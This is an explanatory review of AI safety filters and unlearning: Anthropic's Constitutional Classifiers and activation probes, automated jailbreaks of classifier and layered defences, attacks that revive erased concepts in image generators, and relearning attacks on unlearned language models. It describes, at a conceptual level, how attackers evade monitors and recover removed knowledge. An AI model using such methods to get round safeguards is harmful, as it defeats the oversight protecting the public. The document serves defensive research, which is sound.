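Further testing exposed a weakness in using separate classifiers for requests and answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks in which the request and the answer each looked harmless alone, and the attack was recognizable only when the two were read together. Glukhov and colleagues had predicted this kind of problem for filters that see only the output.

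Disguising a conversation gives the attacker less accurate answers, though, because the model has to do the disguising as well as the thinking. Cunningham and colleagues measured this with Claude Opus 4 on science questions from GPQA Diamond. The model normally got 74.2% right, but it got 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. The first attack therefore removed about half of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second removed about 85%.

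A jailbreak that ruins the answers may be no use to a novice, who can't tell which ones are wrong. But the gap between 49% and 32.3% means some disguises damage the answers much less than others, and Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find better ones. Neither figure comes from a test on weapons questions, where the loss could be larger or smaller.

The remedy was an exchange classifier. It first checks the request alone, like the old input classifier, and then checks the answer together with the request, in batches of tokens as Claude produces it. A coded phrase that seems meaningless in the answer alone may be obvious when read with the request that set up the code. However, the exchange classifier needed about 50% more computation than the two older classifiers.

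### Thirteen faults, then two

Cunningham and colleagues compared the designs by counting high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. Paid attackers found 13 in the older design over 695,000 queries and two in the exchange classifier over 226,000. The rate therefore appears to have fallen by more than half, from 0.0187 to 0.0089 per thousand queries.

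With numbers this small, luck could account for it. Suppose the two designs were equally easy to break. The exchange classifier received 226,000 of the 921,000 queries, or 24.5%, so each of the 15 vulnerabilities had a 24.5% chance of turning up there. The expected number is 3.7, and the chance of seeing two or fewer is

0.755¹⁵ + 15 × 0.245 × 0.755¹⁴ + 105 × 0.245² × 0.755¹³ ≈ 0.25

Even if the new design were no better, a difference this large in its favour would arise by chance about one time in four. That calculation treats each vulnerability as an independent discovery, but one attacker can find several. The two classifiers also protected different versions of Claude, though Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this mattered much.

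The time attackers needed shows the same pattern as the rates but is based on even fewer cases. Four jailbreaks of the older design got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work by the attackers' own estimates. Only one jailbreak of the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours.

The exchange classifier has information that the older pair lacked, so there is good reason to expect it to be stronger. The bounty results are consistent with this but are not enough on their own to establish it.

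### A cheap check and an expensive one

The next design cut the computation by using a cascade, in which two exchange classifiers run in sequence. A small classifier screens everything and passes anything suspicious to a larger one, which makes the decision. If the small one wrongly flags a harmless conversation, the user never notices, because the large one can still let it through. The developers can therefore set the small one to flag even slightly suspicious conversations.

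If screening costs c₁ per conversation, the second check costs c₂, and a share e of conversations goes on to the second check, the average cost is

c₁ + e × c₂

The small classifier cost about a third as much as the large one and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. With the large classifier's cost, c₂, set at 1, the average cost is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. The small classifier accounts for most of this because it checks all the traffic. Together with newer models and more efficient software, the cascade cost 5.4 times less than the single exchange classifier.

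Paid attackers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in the cascade over 569,000 queries, nearly the same rate as for the exchange classifier. None of the five got the model to answer all eight questions at the required level, so the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak. But experts working outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort, as Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote.

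Participants in a bounty with a top prize of $35,000 made more than half a million queries but missed something that a few better-equipped experts found. The bounty was still useful, since most would-be attackers are probably more like the participants than the experts.

### Measuring the model from inside

The final design replaced the small classifier with a probe, which reuses numbers that Claude computes anyway. As a language model processes each token, every layer produces activations, the intermediate numbers on the way to the next word. A probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

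zₜ = W · ψₜ + b

p(harmful) = σ(zₜ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−zₜ))

Here ψₜ is the list of all the activations at token t, W holds the weights, b is a constant, and σ turns the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe reading every layer of a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate small language model needs about eight billion, or roughly 20,000 times as many.

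A probe this simple reacts too strongly to single words, so the researchers trained it on the average of zₜ over the last 16 tokens. If one token scores 8 and the other fifteen score −4, the average is −3.25. The estimated probability of harm is over 99.9% for the single token but about 4% for the average. In everyday use, a running average that gives recent tokens more weight serves the same purpose and takes less memory.

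There was a second difficulty, which the first version's output classifier had shared. Training labels apply to a whole conversation, but the probe has to judge it while it is still going on. Imagine two conversations that open with the same harmless chemistry lesson, and only one of them moves on to a weapon. Ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% during the lesson, because half of the conversations that begin this way have the label "harmful". The researchers therefore weighted the error at each token by

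wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ / τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ / τ)

where z̄ₜ is the averaged score, the sum runs over all the tokens, and τ controls how sharply the weights differ. Tokens that the probe scores as harmless get almost no weight, so it can score the lesson as harmless without penalty in either conversation. A confident false alarm gets a very large weight, which suits a system where one alarm ends the answer.

On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe did almost as well as the separate language model used as the cascade's second stage, and averaging their scores worked better than using either alone. Their mistakes overlapped less than those of two ordinary classifiers. Anthropic also claims that attackers will find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal activations than its output. That is plausible, but these recorded attacks can't test it because none were designed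 to fool a probe. The researchers also chose the best mixture of scores using the same data on which they reported the result, which tends to inflate it slightly.

In the finished system, the probe monitors all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to the larger classifier. The decision then depends on a weighted sum of their scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. Paid attackers spent about 1,700 hours and made 198,000 attempts to break this system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no universal jailbreak.

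One discovery in 198,000 attempts is the lowest rate of the four designs, but one discovery is too few to estimate the rate precisely. At the 95% confidence level, the true rate could be as high as 0.024 per thousand, which is worse than the oldest design's 0.0187. The comparison is firmer when the three newer designs are combined, with eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries against the oldest design's 13 in 695,000. If the newer designs were no more secure, a gap that large would occur by chance about 4% or 5% of the time. This is modest evidence of progress, and it probably understates the improvement, because before testing the last two designs Anthropic raised the rewards for universal attacks and gave participants the test questions and marking schemes.

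### What blocking costs the innocent

Every filter of this kind produces a score, and its owner must set the threshold at which it blocks. Lowering the threshold stops more attacks but also more legitimate requests. A better classifier can stop more attacks while refusing the same number of legitimate requests, but the owner still has to choose a threshold. The prototype that refused 44% of traffic and the later version that raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points used the same method with different settings and training.

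Cunningham and colleagues compared all four designs on cost, robustness and refusals:

| Design | Added computation (oldest = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

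The 0.050% refusal rate comes from a month-long trial on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, run alongside the normal service from December 2025 to January 2026. Anthropic calls it an 87% drop, measured from the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. But when the researchers rebuilt the older design for this comparison, it refused only 0.073% of traffic. Compared with that rate, refusals fell by about a third. The final system also refuses slightly more traffic than the cascade without a probe. The saving in computation is much more impressive. The filter now adds about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, so an owner can no longer plausibly say that screening everything is too expensive.

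A rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals per million exchanges. That figure counts everything the filter blocked, so some of the refusals are correct. But harmful requests about weapons are presumably very rare. If a million exchanges contained 20 of them and the filter caught every one, 480 of the 500 refusals would still be mistakes, even though the filter handled about 99.95% of all exchanges correctly.

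The mistakes are also uneven across topics. Sharma and colleagues found that wrongful refusals increased more noticeably for questions about chemistry, and Cunningham and colleagues report that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. Suppose chemistry made up 1% of traffic and all the refusals fell there. Overall refusal rates of 0.05% and 0.38% would then mean refusing 5% and 38% of chemistry questions. The real pattern is surely less extreme, but an average over all users is a poor guide to how often a working chemist is refused.

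A narrow filter can be strict because most people never ask about its subject. Strictness is much harder with nudity or violence, which come up constantly in art, news and medicine, or with computer security, where attackers and defenders may ask the same question. This may partly explain why filters on image generators let more through than Anthropic's weapons filter, although the companies may also have put less effort into them.

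### Watching the traffic

People did nearly all of the attacking in Anthropic's tests, and they work more slowly than software. The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (February 2026) reports that an automated attack found universal jailbreaks for Constitutional Classifiers for about $330 and for the input filter of OpenAI's GPT-5 for about $210. It recommends that system owners look for suspicious patterns across many requests rather than judge each one alone. In *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (2025), McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues built a layered defence from open models and broke it on 71% of catastrophic-risk questions with an attack designed for layered defences. They advise owners to hide which layer blocked a request and to keep their filters separate from publicly available models.

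The prices cover running the search but not developing the method, which took UK AISI months. A researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with the Institute's help. The Institute has withheld some details and the attack texts, and both companies have added specific countermeasures. For now this keeps the method away from the novices that Constitutional Classifiers are mainly meant to stop. If the method spread, though, later users would pay only the $330.

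McKenzie and colleagues let their filters block up to 15% of harmless requests, which no commercial service could tolerate, and the defence still failed. Conventional attacks had a success rate of zero on the same questions, but as with the defences that Nasr and colleagues retested, this reflected the weakness of those attacks more than the strength of the defence. The system was simpler than a commercial one and probably used much smaller models, so the 71% success rate is not an estimate for Claude or ChatGPT. The rate was 33% without direct access to the defence, a condition closer to a real attacker's position.

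They advise hiding which layer blocked a request because an attacker who knows can work on one layer at a time. Suppose a defence has three layers and each stops 99 attempts in 100. Someone who learns only that an attempt failed may need around a million tries (100 × 100 × 100) to get past all three together. If the attacker also learns which layer was responsible, around 300 may be enough. Error messages that reveal the layer therefore remove most of the benefit of layering.

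Automated attacks need many tries, which makes them easier to detect by looking for patterns across requests. The attack on Constitutional Classifiers took about 660,000 queries. If a filter blocks 0.05% of ordinary traffic, an account making 1,000 ordinary requests a month would have one blocked every two months on average. Ten blocked requests in one month would be almost impossible by chance, so the model's owner could suspend the account or have someone review it. The Institute's researchers attacked GPT-5 from accounts that OpenAI had exempted from bans, and they think ordinary accounts would probably have been banned during the attack.

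An attacker can spread the queries over many cheap accounts. Blocked requests from honest users also tend to come from the same people. A toxicologist, for example, may trigger the filter ten times in a month, each time for the same innocent reason. If the owner bans accounts automatically, the people who already suffer most of the wrongful refusals will lose access altogether. Somebody therefore has to review the suspicious accounts, which costs the owner far more than a probe costs the attacker.

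## Whether erased concepts are gone from image generators

Users of an open-weight generator can switch off its filters, so any protection has to be in the weights. Concept erasure is meant to change the weights so that the model can't generate a chosen subject, such as nudity, a particular celebrity or a painter's style. Most tests use Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open generator from 2022. After erasure, the model usually doesn't produce the subject in response to plain requests, but this doesn't show that the subject is gone.

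### Training a generator to steer away

ESD, the method that Gandikota and colleagues proposed in 2023, reverses the way a caption normally guides a picture. At each step, a diffusion model estimates the noise in the unfinished picture xₜ twice, once with the caption c and once with an empty caption. The difference between the two estimates is the caption's influence, and the software multiplies it by a factor w, often 7.5:

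guided estimate = ε(xₜ) + w × [ε(xₜ, c) − ε(xₜ)]

ESD trains the generator on a caption that names the unwanted subject, with a target in which the caption's influence has the opposite sign. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, write the target as

target = ε₀(xₜ) − η × [ε₀(xₜ, c) − ε₀(xₜ)]

ε₀ is the estimate from a frozen copy of the original generator, and η sets the strength of the erasure. Training adjusts the new generator's weights to reduce the squared difference between its estimate for c and this target.

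Each noise estimate is a long list of numbers. Suppose that for one of these numbers, the original generator estimates 0.20 with an empty caption and 0.50 with the caption "Van Gogh", so the caption adds 0.30. With η = 1, the training target is 0.20 − 0.30 = −0.10. Before training, the guided estimate for a Van Gogh request is 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.30 = 2.45. If training reaches the target and leaves the empty-caption estimate unchanged, the guided estimate becomes 0.20 + 7.5 × (−0.10 − 0.20) = −2.05. The caption then steers the picture away from Van Gogh with the same strength that it used to steer towards him.

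This training only requires the generator to respond differently to Van Gogh's name, which it can do without losing what it learned about him. Steering away from a style may even depend on keeping some representation of it.

UCE, another widely tested method, changes the weights without any training. Words influence the picture through layers called cross-attention, which multiply the numbers for each word by two matrices. One helps determine where in the picture the word acts, and the other what it contributes there. For each matrix W, UCE calculates a replacement W′ such that

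W′ · (unwanted word) ≈ W · (substitute word)

W′ · (word to keep) ≈ W · (word to keep)

"Van Gogh" might then affect the picture as "painting" did before. Researchers call the edit "closed-form" because a formula directly gives the best compromise between these conditions. *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the edit takes about two seconds, compared with about 40 minutes of training for ESD. RECE repeats this kind of edit, each time calculating an input that would still bring the subject back and redirecting that input too.

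According to *VisualErase*, the matrices UCE edits hold 19.2 million of the roughly 859 million weights in the main layers of the network that makes the picture, or about 2%. UCE doesn't change the other weights, so it leaves in place whatever training on Van Gogh's paintings stored in them.

### Asking without the word

In 2023, Pham and colleagues recovered erased concepts from image generators treated with several of the erasure methods then in use. George and colleagues did the same in 2025 by further training erased generators on a few samples. *M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) cites both results and examines how much the erasure depends on prompts being in words.

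Researchers erased ten everyday subjects, such as airplanes and cats, from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time, using ESD, UCE and Receler. Receler also trains the generator against hostile prompts. An automatic detector then checked whether the erased subject appeared in new pictures.

Besides prompts, Weng and colleagues tried learned embeddings and inverted latents, which both have ordinary uses. A learned embedding is a list of numbers that takes the place of a word. Users compute one from sample pictures so that a generator can depict something particular, such as their own dog. An inverted latent is a noisy starting point that software computes from an existing picture, usually to edit that picture. An attacker can prepare either input with the unaltered original generator, or with the erased one if its weights are available.

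| Input | Prepared with | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | – | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Adversarial prompt | – | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Learned embedding | Original generator | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Learned embedding | Erased generator | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Inverted latent, no caption | Original generator | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |
| Inverted latent, no caption | Erased generator | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |

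The percentages are the share of pictures that contained the erased subject. Without erasure, plain prompts produced it 96.1% of the time. Weng and colleagues conclude that current methods mainly break the link between words and images, which is almost what the design of UCE implies. This also fits their finding that inverted latents revived the subject most often with no caption. A caption that named the subject lowered the rate, though the subject still appeared in more than half the pictures when the attacker had prepared the latent with the erased generator. ESD uses the caption to steer the generator away from the subject, so it steers much less without one.

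But the last rows exaggerate how much of the subject is left in the weights. Learned embeddings and inverted latents are both computed from pictures of the subject, so the attacker supplies part of what comes out. A user can compute an embedding for their own dog, which was not in the training data, so an embedding that produces an airplane doesn't prove that airplanes survived the erasure. Inverted latents are worse evidence, because turning a picture into noise and back with the same generator nearly returns the original, whatever it shows. A generator never trained on airplanes might score well above zero on both tests, and the benchmark does not include one for comparison.

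The high rates still matter in practice because many people use generators to edit existing pictures. An erasure that works only on captions gives little protection to someone whose photograph is being edited.

Weng and colleagues also propose a repair. Partway through generation, their software finds the region of the picture that it associates with the erased subject and replaces it with fresh noise. For inverted latents prepared with the erased generator, the repair cut the rate from 92.9% to 35.1% with ESD and from 94.9% to 54.4% with UCE. Because the repair is a separate step, anyone who runs the generator can leave it out, as they could with Stable Diffusion's filter.

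### Training against the attacks

Robust erasure methods look for ways to bring the subject back and train the generator to resist them. Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, describe a loop with two stages. In the attack stage, the weights stay fixed while software searches for an input c* that makes the generator depict the subject again. In the erasure stage, c* stays fixed while training changes the weights to reduce

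loss = |ε(xₜ, c*) − target|² + λ × |ε(xₜ, k) − ε₀(xₜ, k)|²

The first term makes c* lead to a harmless result. The second penalises any change in how the generator responds to an unrelated caption k, such as "a dog on a beach". The number λ sets the balance between erasing one subject and preserving the others. The loop then searches for a new c*, because the old one no longer works.

AdvUnlearn searches for an input, c*, that brings back the erased subject, then runs ESD's training with c* in place of the subject's name. STEREO also alternates between searching and erasing. The searches are slow because every step has to run the generator. AdvUnlearn saves time by judging its candidate input on one random sample per step, but Farashah and colleagues estimate that it still takes about 15 hours.

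Searches that use fewer samples produce weaker attacks. Yin and colleagues compared searches that used 100, ten and one random samples in total, and scored how closely the resulting pictures matched the erased subject. The average score fell from 26.2 to 25.0 and then to 23.8. Training a generator against weak attacks does not push it to resist strong ones.

*VisualErase* compares several methods of erasing Van Gogh's style under seven attacks. Five search for prompts, one learns an embedding, and one starts from a picture and uses no text. The table gives the share of cases in which a classifier still recognised the style.

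| Generator | Plain prompts | Strongest prompt attack | Learned embedding | Text-free attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 76% | 96% | 60% | 76% |
| ESD | 2% | 32% | 8% | 60% |
| RECE | 18% | 64% | 40% | 72% |
| AdvUnlearn | 0% | 2% | 44% | 68% |
| STEREO | 0% | 0% | 4% | 46% |
| VisualErase | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

AdvUnlearn's training almost completely stopped the prompt attacks but made very little difference to the text-free one. The gap was even wider when the subject was Taylor Swift. STEREO stopped six of the seven attacks every time, but the text-free attack still succeeded in 94% of cases. For nudity, the text-free attack succeeded slightly more often after STEREO (47.5%) than on the unaltered generator (42.4%). Adversarial training of image classifiers also protects mainly against the kinds of attack used in the training.

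### The methods of 2026

AEGIS addresses a weakness in erasing a concept by targeting a single word. Li and colleagues used ESD to erase "nudity" and measured how far the generator's noise estimates moved for related words. The estimate for "naked" moved a long way, but those for "sexual" and "erotic" changed much less, so a prompt built around them could still produce nude images. AEGIS therefore replaces the single word in ESD's target with a learned input near the centre of the group of related words.

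AEGIS also differs from AdvUnlearn in how it protects subjects other than the erased one. AdvUnlearn needs a list of captions to preserve, and the result depends on which captions are on it. AEGIS penalises any movement of the weights away from their original values. Erasing and preserving often pull the weights in opposite directions. When they do, AEGIS reduces the part of the erasing step that works against preservation, and reduces it more as training goes on.

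In a test on nudity, a prompt attack called P4D succeeded 100% of the time on the unaltered generator, 87.9% after ESD and 12.1% after AEGIS. For a second prompt attack, UnlearnDiffAtk, the rates were 100%, 73.2% and 8.5%. AEGIS lowered image quality only slightly. FID, which measures how much the statistics of generated pictures differ from those of real ones (lower is better), rose from 16.7 to 17.4. An older method, SalUn, was almost as resistant, but its FID was 33.6, so some of its resistance may have come from making the generator worse overall.

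TEA changes only the text encoder, the part that turns captions into numbers. To erase nudity, Farashah and colleagues used a language model to write 50 explicit captions and paired each with five harmless versions. A second, small network learns to tell from the encoder's output whether a caption was explicit or harmless, while the encoder learns to make the outputs for the two kinds indistinguishable. Training also keeps the output for harmless captions close to what it was before. The whole process takes about five seconds.

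The idea comes with a mathematical bound. If d measures how well a classifier can separate the two kinds of output, on a scale from 0 to 2, then

risk with explicit captions ≤ risk with harmless captions + d / 2

If harmless captions produce nudity 1% of the time and d is 0.1, explicit captions can produce it at most 6% of the time. This bound covers typical explicit captions but not those an attacker has designed to be untypical, so TEA's robustness to attacks has to be tested experimentally.

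On three published collections of adversarial prompts, the average attack success rate fell from 92.6% to 1.1% for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and from 42.8% to 7.5% for the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5. The CLIP score, which measures how well ordinary pictures match their captions, dropped from 31.5 to 30.7 for the older model and from 32.3 to 31.1 for the newer one.

TEA leaves the network that makes the picture unchanged, so everything that network learned about nudity is still there. The protection lasts only while the network is used with the altered encoder. TEA clearly suppresses the concept rather than removing it, but this is useful to the owner of a hosted generator, who controls the encoder.

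VisualErase changes the network that makes the picture. Its training data are pairs of pictures, one with the unwanted subject and one in which software has edited the subject out and kept the rest of the scene. Training adds noise to the first picture and teaches the generator to clean it up into the second. With the mixing rule for noisy pictures, xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε, the target becomes

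target = (xₜ − √aₜ · x_edited) / √(1 − aₜ)

Suppose one number in a picture is 0.8 in the original and 0.2 in the edited version. If √aₜ is 0.6, √(1 − aₜ) is 0.8 and the added noise is 0.5, the noisy value is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.88, and the target is (0.88 − 0.6 × 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.95. The generator learns to predict noise of 0.95 where the true noise was 0.5. Removing the predicted noise then gives the edited value of 0.2 instead of the original 0.8.

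*VisualErase* trains on each pair with both the original caption and an empty one. The empty captions were essential, because after training with the original captions alone, the text-free attack still recovered Van Gogh's style in 66% of cases. Training with empty captions alone cut this to 2%, and using both cut it to zero. FID rose from 14.0 to 14.7 with a further term to preserve other content, and to 22.0 without it. For nudity, FID rose to 15.5, and the generator sometimes put a blur over the body instead of clothing.

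### How far to trust the success rates

The same unlearning method can do well in one paper's tests and poorly in another's. AEGIS reports that the P4D attack succeeded against AdvUnlearn 80.1% of the time, while TEA reports 1.1%. The two teams applied AdvUnlearn to different parts of the generator, and TEA used a fixed set of prompts rather than searching for new ones. A success rate therefore applies only to the versions of the method and the attack that were tested.

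The answer also depends on what counts as a successful attack. Most studies of nudity have used NudeNet, a program that detects exposed body parts. When Farashah and colleagues fed one collection of adversarial prompts to an unaltered newer generator, FLUX.1-dev, NudeNet counted 67.9% of the pictures as successful attacks. LlavaGuard, a model that assesses the whole picture, rated only 11.5% of the same pictures as sexual or nude. NudeNet had flagged the shoulders and midriffs of clothed people.

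The samples are also small. The zero success rates for Van Gogh in the text-free test come from 50 cases, so the true rate could be as high as about 6%.

The designers of each method also mostly chose the attacks used to test it. AEGIS was tested against three prompt attacks, and TEA against prompts that included some optimised with full access to the generator. *VisualErase* reports the broadest test of the three but leaves AEGIS and TEA out of its comparison, so its results don't show how those two would do against an attack without text. Largely the same researchers designed VisualErase and the text-free attack that only VisualErase resists. They deserve credit for finding a weakness that others had missed, but it is unsurprising that their method fixes it. An independent team that studied VisualErase and designed an attack for it would provide a harder test. Earlier defences have failed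 under adaptive attacks like this, which is a reason to expect a worse result.

### What else gets damaged

FID and CLIP scores come from thousands of captions on everyday subjects, so they can hide serious damage to a few subjects. Shi, Farashah and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, looked for such damage by erasing one dog breed, the Chesapeake Bay retriever, and generating pictures of other breeds. A classifier recognised the other breeds every time before the erasure, but 61.5% of the time after RECE, 49.5% after one version of ESD and 49.1% after UCE, although UCE's CLIP score fell by less than 3%.

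Shi and colleagues propose a method that looks up the subject's neighbours in advance and reinforces them. It kept 79.1% of the other breeds recognisable, but the erased breed was still recognisable in 16% of pictures, compared with none for RECE. The same problem arises with people. In *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026) give the example of keeping Will Smith while erasing Barack Obama, and say that preserving such closely related concepts is an unsolved problem. TEA preserves other people fairly well. After it erased ten celebrities at once, a detector recognised 82.6% of the pictures of 100 others, down from 89.8%.

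Damaging a generator can even improve an erasure method's score, because a picture with no face can't show a recognisable celebrity and so counts as a successful erasure. When Farashah and colleagues requested pictures of celebrities erased with ESD, 66% to 74% of the results contained a face, depending on how many celebrities had been erased. With TEA, at least 96.8% did.

### Testing with further training

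Retraining an erased generator alongside one that never learned the subject would test removal much better than any of these attacks. None of the seven attacks on VisualErase retrains the generator. M-ErasureBench also leaves the erased weights unchanged, and AEGIS measures its robustness with prompts. Farashah and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers who modify the weights, and leave resistance to relearning for future work.

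The comparison could also change how we interpret an attack success rate of zero. VisualErase trains the generator to turn a noisy Van Gogh into a realistic scene, which requires it to distinguish a noisy Van Gogh from other noisy pictures. A generator that had never been trained on his work would not have learned to replace his style. A zero success rate under the text-free attack may therefore mean that the generator still recognises the style and has learned to avoid producing it. Further training may or may not quickly undo this avoidance.

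George and colleagues retrained generators after erasure, and a few samples were enough to revive the erased subjects. That is the strongest evidence so far that erasure only suppresses a subject, but it also needs a comparison with generators that never learned the subject, since people routinely teach generators new faces and objects from a handful of pictures. If a generator that had never seen a certain celebrity could learn her face from ten photographs, then an attacker with the weights could undo even perfect removal with ten photographs and a little computing time. Erasing a face or a painter's style from an open-weight generator can't offer much more protection than that, however good the method becomes. A broad subject such as nudity, with countless poses and settings, would probably take more pictures to teach, so removing it could offer more protection.

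## Whether unlearned knowledge is gone from language models

Researchers have tested relearning much more thoroughly in language models than in image generators. Most of this work uses a benchmark and an unlearning method from *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), which claimed that unlearned models lack hazardous knowledge even after a jailbreak. Later tests mostly found that the knowledge was still in the weights, although two newer approaches make it considerably harder to recover.

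### The WMDP test and RMU

Each question in WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) has four possible answers, so a model that knows nothing about the subject should score about 25%. A good unlearning method brings the WMDP score down to that level without lowering the score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge.

The method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), works on a model's activations. The developer picks a random direction u, then trains the model on hazardous and ordinary text to reduce

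loss = Σ |h(t) − c·u|² + λ × Σ |h(t) − h₀(t)|²

The first sum runs over the tokens of the hazardous text and the second over the tokens of the ordinary text. At token t, h(t) is the list of activations in the model being trained, and h₀(t) is the same list in the original model. The number c sets how far along u the target lies, and λ balances the two goals.

Suppose a layer has only two activations, and their values are (3, 1) for a token in a virology paper. If u is (0.6, 0.8) and c is 10, the target cu is (6, 8), and the token adds 3² + 7² = 58 to the loss. Training pushes the activations for every hazardous token towards this same point, which leaves later layers little information to distinguish one token from another. For a token in a cookery article, the target is the original model's activations, and any change from them adds to the loss.

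RMU does lower the scores. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) reports that the biology score of Zephyr-7B, an open language model, fell from 66.5% to about 30%. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the scores of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B fell from 64.0% to 26.7% in biology and from 57.6% to 28.7% in cybersecurity. But its MMLU score also dropped, from 65.1% to 45.5% after unlearning biology and to 52.8% after unlearning cybersecurity. The RMU models that Jang and colleagues tested kept most of their general knowledge, so the damage probably depends on the settings.

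### What prompts can recover

Jang and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods against an attacker who can send prompts and see the probabilities of the possible answers but cannot change the weights. They reworded the WMDP questions in several ways, none of which made much difference to the results for RMU. They also trained probes to read the correct answer from the activations, and found no meaningful trace of it after RMU.

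A method called ELM did worse. It had also cut the biology score to about 30%, but one rewording, which takes an attacker almost no effort, raised the score to 57.3%, restoring about three quarters of what was lost in unlearning. The rewording contained no information about the answers and left the weights unchanged, so the knowledge must still have been in the model. Four other methods resisted the prompts but reduced the models' general knowledge, and some of their resistance may have come from that damage.

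RMU's score of about 30% includes credit for replies that were not valid answers. Only 40% of the RMU model's replies consisted of one of the four letters, and about 40% of those were correct. Jang and colleagues scored every other reply at 25%, the rate for guessing, which gives 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 25% = 31%. The model therefore did better than guessing on the questions it answered properly, although these may have been the easier ones. The results were similar when the researchers instead counted the letter with the highest probability as the model's answer, so RMU probably did more than make the model format its answers badly.

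This is encouraging for the owner of a hosted model whose users can only send prompts. But the researchers tested only a fixed set of rewordings, and an attacker who adapted to RMU might find one that works better.

### What further training can recover

Someone with access to a model's weights has more options. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki and colleagues (2024) restored lost capabilities by making changes inside unlearned models.

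Deeb and Roger (2024) designed a test that doesn't require comparison with a model that was never trained on the facts. They divided the facts into two sets, T and V, chosen so that knowing T is almost no help with V. They applied unlearning to both sets, retrained the model on T alone, and tested it on V. If the model regains the facts in V, they were almost certainly still in its weights, because training on T could hardly have taught them. Xiao and colleagues report that Deeb and Roger found recovery rates above 88% for leading unlearning methods.

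Xiao and colleagues ran the same kind of test on RMU. Their scores are the average probability the model gives the correct answer. The last column shows how much of the drop the retraining reversed.

| Facts | Original model | After RMU | After retraining | Share of the drop reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP cybersecurity | 57.6% | 28.7% | 54.6% | 90% |
| WMDP biology | 64.0% | 26.7% | 49.8% | 62% |
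| Dates of 20th-century events | 68.4% | 33.0% | 64.3% | 88% |

Biology knowledge recovered least, but RMU had also damaged the biology model's general knowledge most, so some of the lasting loss may have been in general ability. Gradient ascent, an older method that trains a model to make the unwanted text less probable, did even worse than RMU. Retraining reversed 98% of its effect in cybersecurity.

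The retraining needed very little data. Xiao and colleagues had three short sentences for each WMDP question, so T contained about 490 sentences on cybersecurity and 350 on biology. They trained on these sentences 100 times over and reported the highest score reached during training, after smoothing out brief jumps. V had only about 40 cybersecurity questions and 30 biology questions, so differences of a few points between methods could be chance, but a rise from 28.7% to 54.6% is hard to explain that way.

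Yang and colleagues, who retrained models on unlearned facts about celebrities, got an even clearer result with TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors. A model can't have read about these authors elsewhere, so the researchers first trained it on the facts. They scored its answers by how much of the correct wording they contained. The model scored 90 before unlearning and 14 after RMU. When it was retrained on a tenth of the unlearned material, it scored 88 on the rest.

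Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, found that fine-tuning an unlearned model on even harmless text can bring back the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. This would be a problem for developers who sell fine-tuning, because a customer could undo the unlearning by accident, and screening the uploaded examples would not prevent it.

The size of this effect is less certain. Yang and colleagues retrained unlearned models on 1,000 examples from Alpaca, an ordinary collection of instructions and answers, and then repeated the questions about celebrities that each unlearned model had got wrong. Accuracy rose from 0% to between 14% and 64%, depending on the model and the method. But each question had three options, so a model that began guessing at random would score 33%, and only two of the 12 combinations of model and method scored higher. The 64%, for gradient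 ascent on a model from Alibaba, looks like real recovery, but most of the other scores could come from guessing.

### Why the knowledge comes back

As Yang and colleagues found, unlearning mostly strengthens neurons that hide a fact. They measured each neuron's contribution as

contribution = h × ∂P/∂h

Here h is the neuron's value, P is the probability of the correct answer, and the slope ∂P/∂h is how fast P changes as h changes. A neuron with a value of 2 contributes +0.2 if its slope is 0.1 and −0.2 if its slope is −0.1. The negative contributions grew most in the parts of the network that determine which earlier words the model draws on.

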